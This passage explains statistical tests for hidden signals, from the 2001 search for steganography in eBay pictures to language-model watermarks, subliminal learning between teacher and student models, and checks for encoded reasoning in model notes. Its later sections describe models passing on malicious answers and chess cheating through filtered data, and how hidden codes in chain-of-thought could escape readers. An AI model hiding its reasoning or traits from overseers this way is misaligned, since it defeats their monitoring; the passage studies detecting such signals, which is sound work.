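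Hiding the answers would have prevented Morton from adjusting a chart to fit what he already knew about *Sanditon*. For the same reason, *The idea of progress in forensic authorship analysis* proposes validating the whole protocol for answering a question in a case, instead of a piece of software or a general approach. The trial then also tests the analyst's decisions about which sentences to leave out.

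PAN, a series of shared evaluations for authorship software, used much of this design in 2019. The organisers gave competing teams fan fiction in four languages, with samples from a list of candidate authors. The unknown texts came from different fictional worlds than the samples, so a program could not succeed just by recognising a subject. Some of the unknown texts were by authors not on the list, and a program had to decline to name anyone for these. The organisers withheld the answers and scored the programs themselves.

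A trial also needs enough texts. A method that is wrong 14 per cent of the time will still get twenty texts in a row right about one time in twenty. Cusum's advocates offered dozens of successful examples, but they had picked the examples themselves and knew who had written them.

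## The 2001 search for hidden messages in web images

In 2001 Niels Provos and Peter Honeyman, two computer scientists at the University of Michigan, searched about two million pictures for hidden messages. In a search that large, a detector that wrongly flags one in a hundred pictures with no hidden message would raise thousands of false alarms, so they also needed a way to check the flagged pictures.

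### Rumours about auction pictures

In February 2001, *Terror groups hide behind Web encryption* (Kelley, 2001) reported in USA Today that Osama bin Laden's followers were hiding maps and photographs of targets in pictures on pornographic websites. The article relied heavily on unnamed officials and gave no example of such a picture. Two weeks later, *Secret Messages Come in .Wavs* (McCullagh, 2001) described the work of WetStone Technologies, a company developing detection software for the US Air Force. WetStone said it had found several hidden messages on eBay and Amazon, according to *The case of the missing code* (Manjoo, 2002).

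Honeyman (2001) explained that Kelley's article prompted the Michigan researchers to try their new detection tools, and that McCullagh's article led them to eBay.

### What the detector measured

Most pictures on the web are JPEG files. The format divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 whole numbers called coefficients. Changing a coefficient by one is invisible to a person, so a program can hide a message by replacing the last binary digit of many coefficients with the digits of the message.

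This swaps values within fixed pairs. A 2 can become a 3 and a 3 can become a 2, but neither can become a 4. Suppose a picture has 1,000 coefficients equal to 2 and 600 equal to 3. An encrypted message has about as many ones as zeros, so if it fills all 1,600 places, about 800 will end up as 2s and 800 as 3s. Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, looked for this levelling with the statistic

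χ² = Σ (yᵢ − yᵢ*)² / yᵢ*

Here yᵢ is the number of coefficients with the even value of pair i, and yᵢ* is the average of the two counts in that pair. In the example, the untouched picture contributes (1,000 − 800)²/800 = 50, and the picture with a message contributes almost nothing.

A low χ² is therefore suspicious, which reverses the usual logic of a test. The null hypothesis is that random-looking data have evened out the pairs, and a picture is cleared only if that hypothesis is rejected. The researchers called the resulting p-value the "probability of embedding", although a p-value is not the probability that a picture contains a message.

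Their software, Stegdetect, looked for traces of three free programs for hiding messages. JSteg fills coefficients in order from the start of the picture, so the p-value stays high until the message ends and then drops. JPHide follows a fixed table to select coefficients and skips some of them. OutGuess 0.13b, an early version of a program Provos had written, scatters the message at random, so Stegdetect checked one stretch of the picture after another. A newer version of OutGuess also corrected the coefficient counts that hiding a message disturbs, and Stegdetect could not detect it.

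### Seventeen thousand flags

Stegdetect flagged about 17,000 of the two million eBay pictures, or 0.85 per cent. About 15,000 of those flags were for JPHide. A later article, *Hide and Seek* (Provos and Honeyman, 2003), added a million pictures from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. LinuxSecurity's *Scanning USENET for Steganography* puts the number of suspicious pictures there at about 20,000. The table gives the rates for each program and the share of planted messages that Stegdetect missed in the 2001 trials.

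| Hiding program | Planted messages missed | eBay pictures flagged | Usenet pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSteg | 2% | 0.003% | 0.007% |
| JPHide | 15–60% | 1% | 2.1% |
| OutGuess 0.13b | 60% | 0.1% | 0.14% |

The researchers thought most of the flags were false. Drawings and pictures with plain backgrounds set off the detector, and many web pictures were of poor quality. They had adjusted the detector on about 1,500 photographs from a single digital camera, none of which it wrongly flagged. At the eBay rate, 1,500 pictures would produce about 13 flags on average, and the chance of getting none would be about 3 in a million. The camera photographs were therefore a poor reference distribution for estimating how many false alarms to expect on eBay.

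In December 2001, Provos added a check to Stegdetect to reduce false positives, according to his release notes, *outguess and stegdetect downloads*. But Khalind, Hernandez-Castro and Aziz (2013), in *A study on the false positive ratio of Stegdetect*, still found high false positive rates in a later version. At the default setting, it flagged about 7 per cent of 40,303 pictures from Google as containing messages hidden with JPHide, and about 12 per cent of 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. At the most sensitive setting, the Google figure was 58 per cent. They assumed that nearly all these pictures were innocent, which is surely right for the cats and dogs. A flag rate can therefore depend more on the detector's setting and the kind of picture than on hidden messages.

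### Ten messages in a million pictures

When very few of the items a detector examines contain what it is meant to find, most of its alarms will be false even if it seldom makes mistakes. The share of items that do contain it is called the base rate, and ignoring that share is the *base-rate fallacy*. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of having the disease.

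Provos and Honeyman applied the same formula to pictures. If S means that a picture contains a message and D that the detector flags it, then

P(S | D) = P(S) · P(D | S) / [P(S) · P(D | S) + P(not S) · P(D | not S)]

Suppose ten pictures in a million contain messages, and the detector flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag nine pictures with messages and about 10,000 without, so about one in 1,100 flagged pictures would contain a message.

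A detector that never missed a message would raise the number of real flags only from nine to ten. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would leave 1,000 false flags and raise the share of real flags almost tenfold. About half the flags would be real if the false-positive rate were around one in 100,000, roughly the rate Axelsson thought an alarm for computer break-ins would need. Provos and Honeyman accepted a high miss rate because reducing false flags mattered more than catching every message.

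The other way to improve the share is to test the flagged pictures again. The table shows the effect of further tests, assuming each is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent.

| | Pictures with messages | Innocent pictures | Share with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged once | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Flagged twice | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
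| Flagged three times | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

Each flag multiplies the odds that a picture contains a message by 0.9/0.01 = 90. A second flag raises the probability from one in 1,100 to about one in 13.

Running a similar statistic on the same coefficients is a poor confirmation because its errors may not be independent of the first test's. If plain backgrounds trigger false alarms in both tests, the second might flag half of the first one's false alarms instead of one in a hundred. About 5,000 innocent pictures would then remain alongside the eight real ones, which would still make up less than 0.2 per cent of the total.

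### Guessing the passwords

In the second stage, Provos and Honeyman's program Stegbreak tried passwords from a dictionary on each flagged picture. The dictionary had about 850,000 words from several languages for the eBay pictures, and they expanded it to 1.8 million entries for Usenet, including four-digit PINs and short phrases. About 60 computers shared the eBay work, and 230 shared the Usenet work.

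The program also had to recognise a correct guess. The older of JPHide's two versions stores 40 bits that it calculates from the password and the picture, so Stegbreak could repeat the calculation for each guess and compare the results. A wrong password matches by chance about once in 2⁴⁰ (1.1 trillion) attempts. Trying 850,000 words on 15,000 pictures takes about 13 billion attempts, so the chance of even one false match is about 1 per cent. The newer version stores more bits, which makes false matches rarer still. A match would have been convincing because chance was unlikely to produce it, as with a long decoding when the key allows little freedom.

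Stegbreak had no such check for OutGuess and could test only whether the stated length of the message was plausible and whether the data looked random. The length is a 16-bit number, so even if only one value were acceptable, about 13 of the 850,000 words would pass for every picture, and in practice many lengths are acceptable. The researchers found too many candidate passwords for the search to be worthwhile. On Usenet they tried passwords only on the pictures flagged for JSteg and JPHide, so the OutGuess flags there remained unresolved.

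To check that the computers were working, the researchers put *tracer images*, pictures with planted messages, into every Stegbreak job. The program found the right passwords for all of them, so its failure to open the other pictures wasn't due to faulty software or an idle machine. But the tracers went directly into the password search, so they didn't test whether Stegdetect would have flagged them. They also couldn't show how many real users chose passwords in the dictionary. A fuller control would have mixed planted pictures with the eBay downloads before Stegdetect ran, using messages of different sizes and passwords chosen by people who had not seen the dictionary.

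An ABC News report accidentally provided a test of both stages. It showed a picture that, according to WetStone's president, Chet Hosmer, contained a hidden image of a B-52 bomber. Provos ran his tools on the picture and described the results in a message reproduced in *Hidden image extracted from ABC News report* (McCullagh, 2001). Stegdetect flagged the picture for JSteg, and Stegbreak found the password, "abc", in one second. The hidden image was an aerial view of a military airport. Provos called it "the first real hidden message that we have found", though its makers had hidden it for a demonstration.

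In another trial, reported by Kolata (2001) in *Veiled Messages of Terrorists May Lurk in Cyberspace*, someone sent Provos a photograph and told him it contained a short, unencrypted message, but he could not detect it. This fits the figures in the 2003 article, where Stegdetect missed fewer than 10 per cent of JSteg messages over 150 bytes but almost all of those under 50 bytes, which is enough space for a time and a place.

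### Candidates and messages

Neither the eBay search nor the Usenet search found any hidden messages. WetStone, which had also searched eBay, seemed to have found many. Hosmer told Kolata that about 0.6 per cent of millions of pictures on auction and pornography sites had hidden messages, and that the messages from eBay were encrypted and unreadable.

Hosmer's figure is close to the 0.85 per cent that Stegdetect flagged on eBay, and false alarms could explain both. The fact that the messages were unreadable doesn't support his claim, because the last digits of the coefficients would also be unreadable in a picture with nothing hidden in it. Sellers who saved one photograph at different compression settings would produce different digits without hiding anything, which could explain why Hosmer saw the same photographs repeatedly with different messages.

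By July 2002 his estimate had fallen. He told Manjoo that about one picture in 100,000 looked suspicious, and that WetStone believed only one in 15 to 20 million contained a hidden message. The first figure is 1/600 of 0.6 per cent.

That same month Kelley reported in *USA Today* that al-Qaeda operatives had been sending hundreds of messages in eBay pictures. Manjoo pointed out that at Hosmer's new rate, finding even a hundred would mean checking more than a billion pictures, while eBay had hosted fewer than half a billion auctions since the attacks of September 2001. The government might have had better software or known where to look, but eBay said that no federal agency had contacted it about the matter. According to CBS News, *USA Today* later found strong evidence that Kelley had fabricated substantial parts of at least eight major stories. This makes his unnamed sources hard to rely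 on, though it doesn't show that he invented the eBay messages.

A flagged picture is only a candidate until someone recovers a message from it or shows that it affects a receiver. Recovering the message is more direct proof, but showing an effect could work even if nobody can break the encryption. Recompressing a picture can destroy the data hidden in it, so investigators who suspected a particular buyer could recompress a random half of the pictures he downloads before they reach him. If he went to meetings after receiving unaltered pictures but missed meetings after receiving altered ones, he must have been getting information from the pictures.

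### What finding nothing rules out

A failed password search is weak evidence that a single flagged picture has no message. Provos and Honeyman cited a study in which nearly 25 per cent of passwords were vulnerable to a dictionary search. If that rate applied here, the search would fail for about 75 per cent of pictures with a message and practically all pictures without one, so a failure would lower the odds of a message by only a quarter. If the sender had used a long random password, the search would fail whether or not there was a message, so the failure wouldn't change the odds.

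The evidence is much stronger when a search can cover every possible key. JSteg-Shell, a version of JSteg with encryption, used so few effective keys that a single computer could try them all within four days. Such a search would have found even a well-chosen password.

Across two million pictures, even a weak search can rule out widespread use. Suppose Stegdetect detects 40 per cent of JPHide messages, the worst rate in the 2001 trials, and a quarter of senders use a password in the dictionary. Each message then has a 10 per cent chance of being detected and decrypted. If 0.6 per cent of the eBay pictures had contained JPHide messages, the search should have decrypted about 1,200 of the 12,000. With only a hundred messages, the chance of decrypting none would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. With ten, it would be about 35 per cent, so decrypting none is compatible with a handful of messages.

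This calculation assumes that each sender chose a password independently. A hundred messages from one trained group might all have strong passwords, in which case the search would find none of them. Kolata reported a former French defence official's claim that men planning to bomb the US embassy in Paris had orders to communicate only through pictures posted on the internet. The Michigan search could easily have missed a few pictures from such a group.

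The researchers may also have looked in the wrong place. In *Did Bin Laden use steganography to hide files on eBay?* (2001), McCullagh objected that Kelley's original article never mentioned eBay. The Usenet search partly addressed this objection, but it added only one source.

In 2001 Provos and Honeyman concluded that there was most likely no significant use of steganography on the internet. Their 2003 article more cautiously concluded that either steganography was not widely used or they were looking in the wrong place. They argued that even if many people used undetectable programs, some would have used the popular ones that Stegdetect could recognise. This argument is reasonable for the general public, but much less so for a small group that had read about Stegdetect, which was free to download. Provos told Manjoo, "My negative result doesn't indicate that the hidden communications aren't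 there."

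## Watermarks and subliminal learning: hidden signals in model text that tests confirm

The eBay search found no hidden messages, and nobody knew whether there were any. Two kinds of hidden signal in language model text are easier to test for, because researchers can produce the signals themselves and compare texts with and without them. One is the watermark, which a developer adds on purpose and detects with a secret key. The other is *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to it.

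### Counting green words

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to mark text by biasing this draw. A secret function of the previous token splits the vocabulary at random into a "green list" and a "red list", so a word can be green in one place and red in another. The program then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.

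With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the model is equally likely to write "big" or "large" and only "large" is green, the chance of "large" rises from 50 to 88 per cent. But if "Obama" has a 99.9 per cent chance of following "Barack", that chance falls only to 99.3 per cent, even when "Obama" is red and every alternative is green. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices that make little difference to the reader. It is weak in text that leaves few choices, such as computer code or a passage the model has memorised.

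A detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. The null hypothesis is that whoever wrote the text knew nothing about the lists. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and G of the text's T tokens are green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

This is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds its expected value. For a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, we expect 100 green tokens. If there are 130, z = 30/7.07, or about 4.2, and the p-value is about 1 in 90,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrated the test with a threshold of z = 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. When they generated watermarked texts of about this length, 98.4 per cent exceeded the threshold.

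Light editing doesn't remove the watermark. Suppose all 1,000 tokens of a text are green and an opponent who knows the lists changes 200 of them. Each change can turn two tokens red, because it also alters the list for the next token. At worst, 600 tokens stay green, which still gives a z-score of 6.3.

### Phrases that repeat

The formula treats every token as a separate coin toss, but a repeated phrase gets the same colours each time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out that if "Obama" is green after "Barack", a long human-written article about Barack Obama could set off the detector.

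Suppose the 200 tokens in the example contain only 40 different pairs of neighbouring tokens, each occurring five times. If the second token is green in 26 of those pairs, G is 130 and z is again 4.2. But there were only 40 tosses, and 26 green out of 40 gives a z of 1.9 and a p-value of about 0.03, so the formula made the result look thousands of times less likely than it was.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a real example of an unmarked 256-token text with a p-value of 10⁻²¹. The remedy is to score each combination of a token and its context only once. The z-score also assumes that G follows a normal curve. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that this assumption suits large samples. For short texts, a detector can use the exact distribution instead.

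### Drawing the key again

In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) devised a way to get a valid p-value without assuming anything about how often words repeat. Their key is a long list of random numbers, each of which determines the choice of one token. If a model should open a letter with "Dear" 70 per cent of the time and "Hello" 30 per cent, the program writes "Dear" when the next number on the list is 0.7 or lower and "Hello" when it is higher. The greetings still appear in their usual proportions, but anyone with the list can see that "Hello" always falls on a number above 0.7.

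To test a text, the detector measures how well it lines up with the key. It then draws T new keys at random, measures how well the text lines up with each of those, and calculates

p = (1 + number of new keys that fit at least as well) / (T + 1)

If none of 999 new keys fits the text as well as the real one, p is 0.001. A text full of repeated phrases may fit some keys unusually well, but it is as likely to fit a new key as the real one. The test requires exchangeability, as did the permutation test in the Genesis experiment, where the critics had good reason to doubt it. Exchangeability holds by design in the watermark test because the provider drew the key at random and an author who never saw the key can't have written to suit it.

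Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the watermark on three models. With two of them, 35 tokens were enough to detect it at p = 0.01, even after random edits to between 40 and 50 per cent of the tokens. The third model answered users' instructions, which left it fewer choices of wording. The watermark was detectable at that level in only about a quarter of its answers, whose median length was around 100 tokens.

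The limit on false positives is an average over randomly chosen keys, so it may not hold for a particular key. A provider who happens to draw a bad key and uses it on a million texts could get false positives at more than the guaranteed rate.

### Looking for a watermark without the key

Someone without the key can still test whether a model uses a watermark by asking it the same sort of question many times. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The sentence began with words such as "I bought", followed by a digit repeated several times. With a green-list watermark, the repeated digit determines which fruits are green, and the verb is too far back to affect this.

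Gloaguen and colleagues combined ten openings with nine digits and used 100 answers for each combination to estimate how often the model picked a particular fruit. An unmarked model may choose one fruit more than the others, but we wouldn't expect it to avoid that fruit after every string of sevens, whatever the verb. They counted consistent shifts of this kind and compared the count with those from 10,000 random shuffles of the estimates.

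Kuditipudi's watermark needs a different test, because it doesn't change the probabilities of any single answer. The provider starts at a random point on the list of numbers each time, and the same prompt with the same starting point gives the same answer. If the list has k numbers, the expected count of different answers to n identical prompts is

k · (1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)

A thousand requests should give about 251 different answers if the list has 256 numbers, and about 791 if it has 2,048. An unmarked model should give close to a thousand if the prompt invites variety. Comparing many answers can therefore clearly reveal a watermark that is invisible in any one of them, much as Cachin's prisoners become easier to catch the more they write.

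On seven open models, these tests and one for a third kind of watermark typically gave significant results only when the matching watermark was present. The most expensive test cost less than $3. Gloaguen and colleagues found no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, the leading models of the time; the lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135. This is reasonable evidence that these models had none of the three kinds of watermark, but a provider could have used a design the tests don't cover.

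### False alarms on computer code

By 2026, researchers were testing watermark detectors on large sets of unmarked texts. *VOW* (2026) reports 6 false positives in a million web texts at a threshold where theory predicts 10. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that its detector's false-positive rate also stayed within the stated limit on a million Wikipedia passages.

A detector that is accurate on one kind of text can fail on another. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) compares false-positive rates across many keys and several kinds of unmarked text. The table gives results for Kirchenbauer's scheme and one version of SynthID, Google's watermark, both set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts.

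| Unmarked text | Kirchenbauer's scheme: average rate | Keys with a rate above 1.5% | SynthID: average rate | Keys with a rate above 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 1.00% | 0.1% | 1.12% | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 1.03% | 8.5% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Scientific papers | 1.05% | 16.8% | 2.04% | 95.3% |
| Computer code | 1.13% | 23.8% | 34.12% | 100% |

A lecturer who used this SynthID detector on programming homework would wrongly accuse about a third of the students who wrote their own code. Another version of SynthID had an average false-alarm rate of 0.99 per cent on code, so the problem isn't common to all watermarks. The average for Kirchenbauer's scheme is much better, but nearly a quarter of its keys gave too many false alarms on code. Testing keys on unmarked text and discarding the bad ones protects only against errors on the kinds of text tested.

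Checking a text against more than one key also raises the risk of a false positive. A provider might do this if it gives each customer a separate key to trace leaks. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that the bound on false positives rises with the number of keys. At Kirchenbauer's threshold of z = 4, a single key has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of flagging an innocent text. With a thousand independent keys, the chance that at least one flags it is about 3 per cent.

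Some watermarks encode a customer number instead. *XMark* (2026) warns that their decoders can return a number even from a text with no watermark. A provider therefore has to confirm that a text is watermarked before decoding the number, or it may blame an innocent customer.

### Owls in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a model's text carries a signal that nobody put there deliberately. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. They gave a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical request, which supplies five numbers and asks for up to ten more of at most three digits each. The experimenters threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right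 format. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the owl instruction, to reproduce the remaining replies.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student models named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students of a teacher with no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

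Teachers that gave malicious answers passed on this behavior too, and their students produced harmful replies. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, for this experiment.

The control students' 12 per cent matters as much as the 60 because training on any lists of numbers might change a model's answers about animals, and the controls show how large that effect is. Training several students of each kind also helps, since one may come to favour owls by chance. If five students learn from an owl teacher and five from a neutral one, there are 252 ways to choose which five get the owl label. If all five owl students score higher than all five controls, p is 1/252, or about 0.004. Asking each student thousands of extra questions wouldn't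 lower this figure, because there would still be only 252 ways to assign the labels.

### Could the numbers simply mention owls?

Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suspected the filters had missed some meaningful reference to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not match them to traits better than chance.

The strongest evidence against Hickok's explanation is that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen student, as *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes. Some of the same researchers worked on the original study. If the lists had contained a reference to owls that any capable reader could pick up, the Qwen student should have learned from it too.

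In a related experiment, *phantom transfer*, the teacher has a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, and answers ordinary questions. Filters then remove answers that refer to it. This preference does pass between different models, but Feng and colleagues report that people and other models can often spot traces of it in the answers that remain.

As another control, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's replies, so the student learned from the same numbers in a different order and after different requests. This sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Paraphrase tests of model reasoning similarly change the form of a text to see whether its effect persists.

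### Transfer between different models

Later work showed that the failure between GPT-4.1 and Qwen was not a general rule. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models with public training histories, which let them change the random starting weights, the training data and the design separately. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unaltered model.

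The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase among those students, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
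| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Permutation tests gave p = 0.00005 for every row, the lowest value possible with 20,000 shuffles, so the transfer between different models is real, though mostly much weaker. The median increases overstate the typical effect because they leave out the students that did not beat every control. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

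Tang and colleagues nearly used a faulty control. They discovered that a published set of Pythia models, which was supposed to have different starting weights, did not, so they had to train new models. Otherwise, they would have mistaken transfer between models with the same starting weights for transfer between models with different ones.

Their results weaken the original argument but do not overturn it. Failure to transfer no longer proves that a signal is specific to one model, since a small effect may have gone unnoticed. But references to owls that anyone could read would not explain why the same lists work so much better on a copy of the teacher than on other models.

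### How the numbers carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues partly explained the difference. They proved that if teacher and student start with the same weights, then under certain conditions a student that learns to imitate the teacher on any data also moves closer to the teacher in other respects.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for this movement inside two models. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a particular direction. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal had nearly the same effect on the teacher as adding one such vector. The student developed a similar vector during training, but students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers did not.

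To check that the vector caused the preference, they removed it from the teacher while the teacher was writing, and students picked up almost none of the preference. When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. The vector also predicted which animal preferences students would pick up. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector did not make the model name the animal, and students of those teachers did not pick up the preference.

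This may also explain why the effect is mostly confined to one model. Different models represent the same concept differently, so a direction that means "owl" in one may mean nothing in another. Vectors from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

Researchers still disagree about which features of the lists matter. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the biased teacher's replies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, these lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect, which means that much of the signal lay in which numbers were common. In OLMo, they kept only 5 to 36 per cent. Cloud's shuffled lists also lost most of their effect, so the feature that carries the signal seems to vary from one model to another.

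### When the effect disappears

A student may fail to pick up a trait for reasons unrelated to the numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a standing instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in about 98 per cent of its answers. The figure was about 1 per cent with Qwen's usual instruction and 13 per cent with none, the latter not far above the untrained model's 9 per cent.

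Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of *LoRA*, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. They reported that the effect faded when the add-on was too small or too large. Feng and colleagues traced part of this pattern to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When they chose the best rate for each size, the smallest add-on worked best. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student model with the smallest add-on named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student trained by adjusting all its weights.

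Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be a simple way to imitate its numbers. Students also acquire the trait when all their weights are trained, but they need far more lists. Tang and colleagues found the effect in a small model trained without LoRA, so LoRA isn't essential.

The way researchers ask about a trait can also hide it. Many of Feng's students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a short story. An experimenter who asked only the first question would have missed the trait in those students.

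### Skills and conditional habits

Dubiński and colleagues tested traits that are harder to produce than a favourite animal, which takes only a one-line instruction. They trained a teacher model to count letters in strings of words, had it answer unrelated questions, and removed anything to do with spelling or counting. A student model trained on 11,000 of the remaining answers improved its letter-counting score from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A control student that learned from an untrained model's answers to the same questions scored 26.6 per cent. With a different training setup, a student of the letter-counting teacher reached 59.8 per cent.

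Another teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. Its student was trained only on numbers but answered in French on 23.5 per cent of requests with a woman's name and never on requests with a man's. A third teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of control teachers.

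The chess students were trained on the teacher's text and also on the probabilities it assigned to its 32 most likely tokens at each step, which a reader of the text would not have. The letter-counting students were trained on the text alone, so their results are better evidence of a signal in the text itself.

### An effect without a sender

None of these teachers was told to hide anything in its numbers, and the numbers contain no sentence to decode. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, did without a teacher. They generated random numbers between 0 and 999 and estimated how training on each one would change a model's answer about its favourite animal. A new student trained without numbers estimated to push it away from elephants was more likely to name the elephant.

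The random numbers contained no information about elephants until Long and Paulo chose which ones to skip. Their selection supplied it, much as the choice of rabbis' names could supply a code in *War and Peace*. A change in the student is therefore good evidence that the data contain a signal that affects it, but doesn't show that another model put the signal there. Someone could have introduced it by filtering the data afterwards for an unrelated reason.

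### Testing a text and testing a reader

Someone with the right key can test a single 200-token text for a watermark in moments. At the 98.4 per cent detection rate in Kirchenbauer's trial, a negative result cuts the odds that the text is watermarked by a factor of about 60, provided nobody has edited it heavily. With the wrong key, the test can't show whether the text has a watermark.

To test for subliminal learning, the tester trains some student models on the suspect data and others on control data, then compares their behaviour. The tester doesn't need a key or any idea of where the signal lies, but the test takes much more text than a watermark test, typically thousands of lists. The result applies to the whole collection, so it can't show that one particular list carries a preference for owls.

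A negative result is also harder to interpret, because the tester may have chosen the wrong student, training settings or question. As a positive control, the tester can help address this by training other students in the same way on data from a teacher known to pass on a preference. But this control covers only signals that affect this kind of student, and data from an unknown model might affect only copies of that model.

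## Unintelligible model reasoning and tests for a hidden code

Some reasoning models write odd text in their notes, and nobody knows whether it carries a signal, because researchers didn't put it there deliberately as they would a watermark. It may be a code that helps the model think, or it may do nothing.

### Odd words in a model's notes

In 2025 Schoen and colleagues reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used language strangely in its chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues reprint one of the passages and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at *encoded reasoning*. Encoded reasoning is written reasoning that helps the model but that a reader can't understand or would misread. Jose (2025) used another model to judge legibility and described illegible passages in the written reasoning of several models. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language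 model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found GPT-5 using ordinary words such as "marinade" in its reasoning with no clear purpose.

If "marinade" is part of a code, it has a private meaning that the model relies on when it reads its notes back. But training may just have distorted the model's vocabulary. Developers reward reasoning models mainly for right answers, and if nothing rewards readable notes, an odd word can replace an ordinary one. "Marinade" might only mean "think about this for longer". The word could also serve no purpose. This training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote on the way to a right answer, including words that didn't help, so a word that appeared in a few early successes can become a habit.

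These explanations overlap. An odd word with a consistent meaning works as a code even if nothing in training encouraged the model to hide anything. Asking another model whether the notes look strange can't distinguish between the explanations. As with the Voynich manuscript, there is also no agreed sample of harmless oddities for comparison.

Deleting the odd words seems a better way to test whether the model needs them or they are residue, but it requires a control because deleting ordinary words also reduces accuracy. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Roger (2025) trained a model on mathematical notes with words missing at random. Losing 5 per cent of the words slightly reduced its accuracy, and losing 20 per cent reduced it much more. A fall in accuracy after deleting "marinade" would therefore mean little unless deleting the same number of ordinary words caused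 a smaller fall.

### Paraphrase, then retrain

Roger's main experiment tested for a code without assuming which words belonged to it. A model might encode information in its choice of synonyms or in the way it formats a list. Rewriting the notes should destroy such a code. The test, known as *paraphrase-and-distil*, has four steps.

1. Collect notes that led to right answers. Roger used 10,000 sets of notes on mathematical problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
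2. Ask another model to rewrite them, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording and standardising the format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this.
3. Take two copies of the *base model*, the version from before the reinforcement learning in which a code might have developed. Train one copy on the original notes and the other on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

If the model had relied on a code in the wording, the copy that learned from paraphrases should have done worse, but the two copies did about equally well. Copies trained to leave the notes empty, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly. The notes therefore helped through their content, not just by giving the model extra time to compute.

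Paraphrasing the notes while the model is still thinking would be simpler than retraining it, but unfamiliar notes can distract a model that isn't using a code. Roger found that asking the model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks, with no paraphrasing, cut its accuracy by 7 per cent. Retraining gives the model a chance to get used to the new style.

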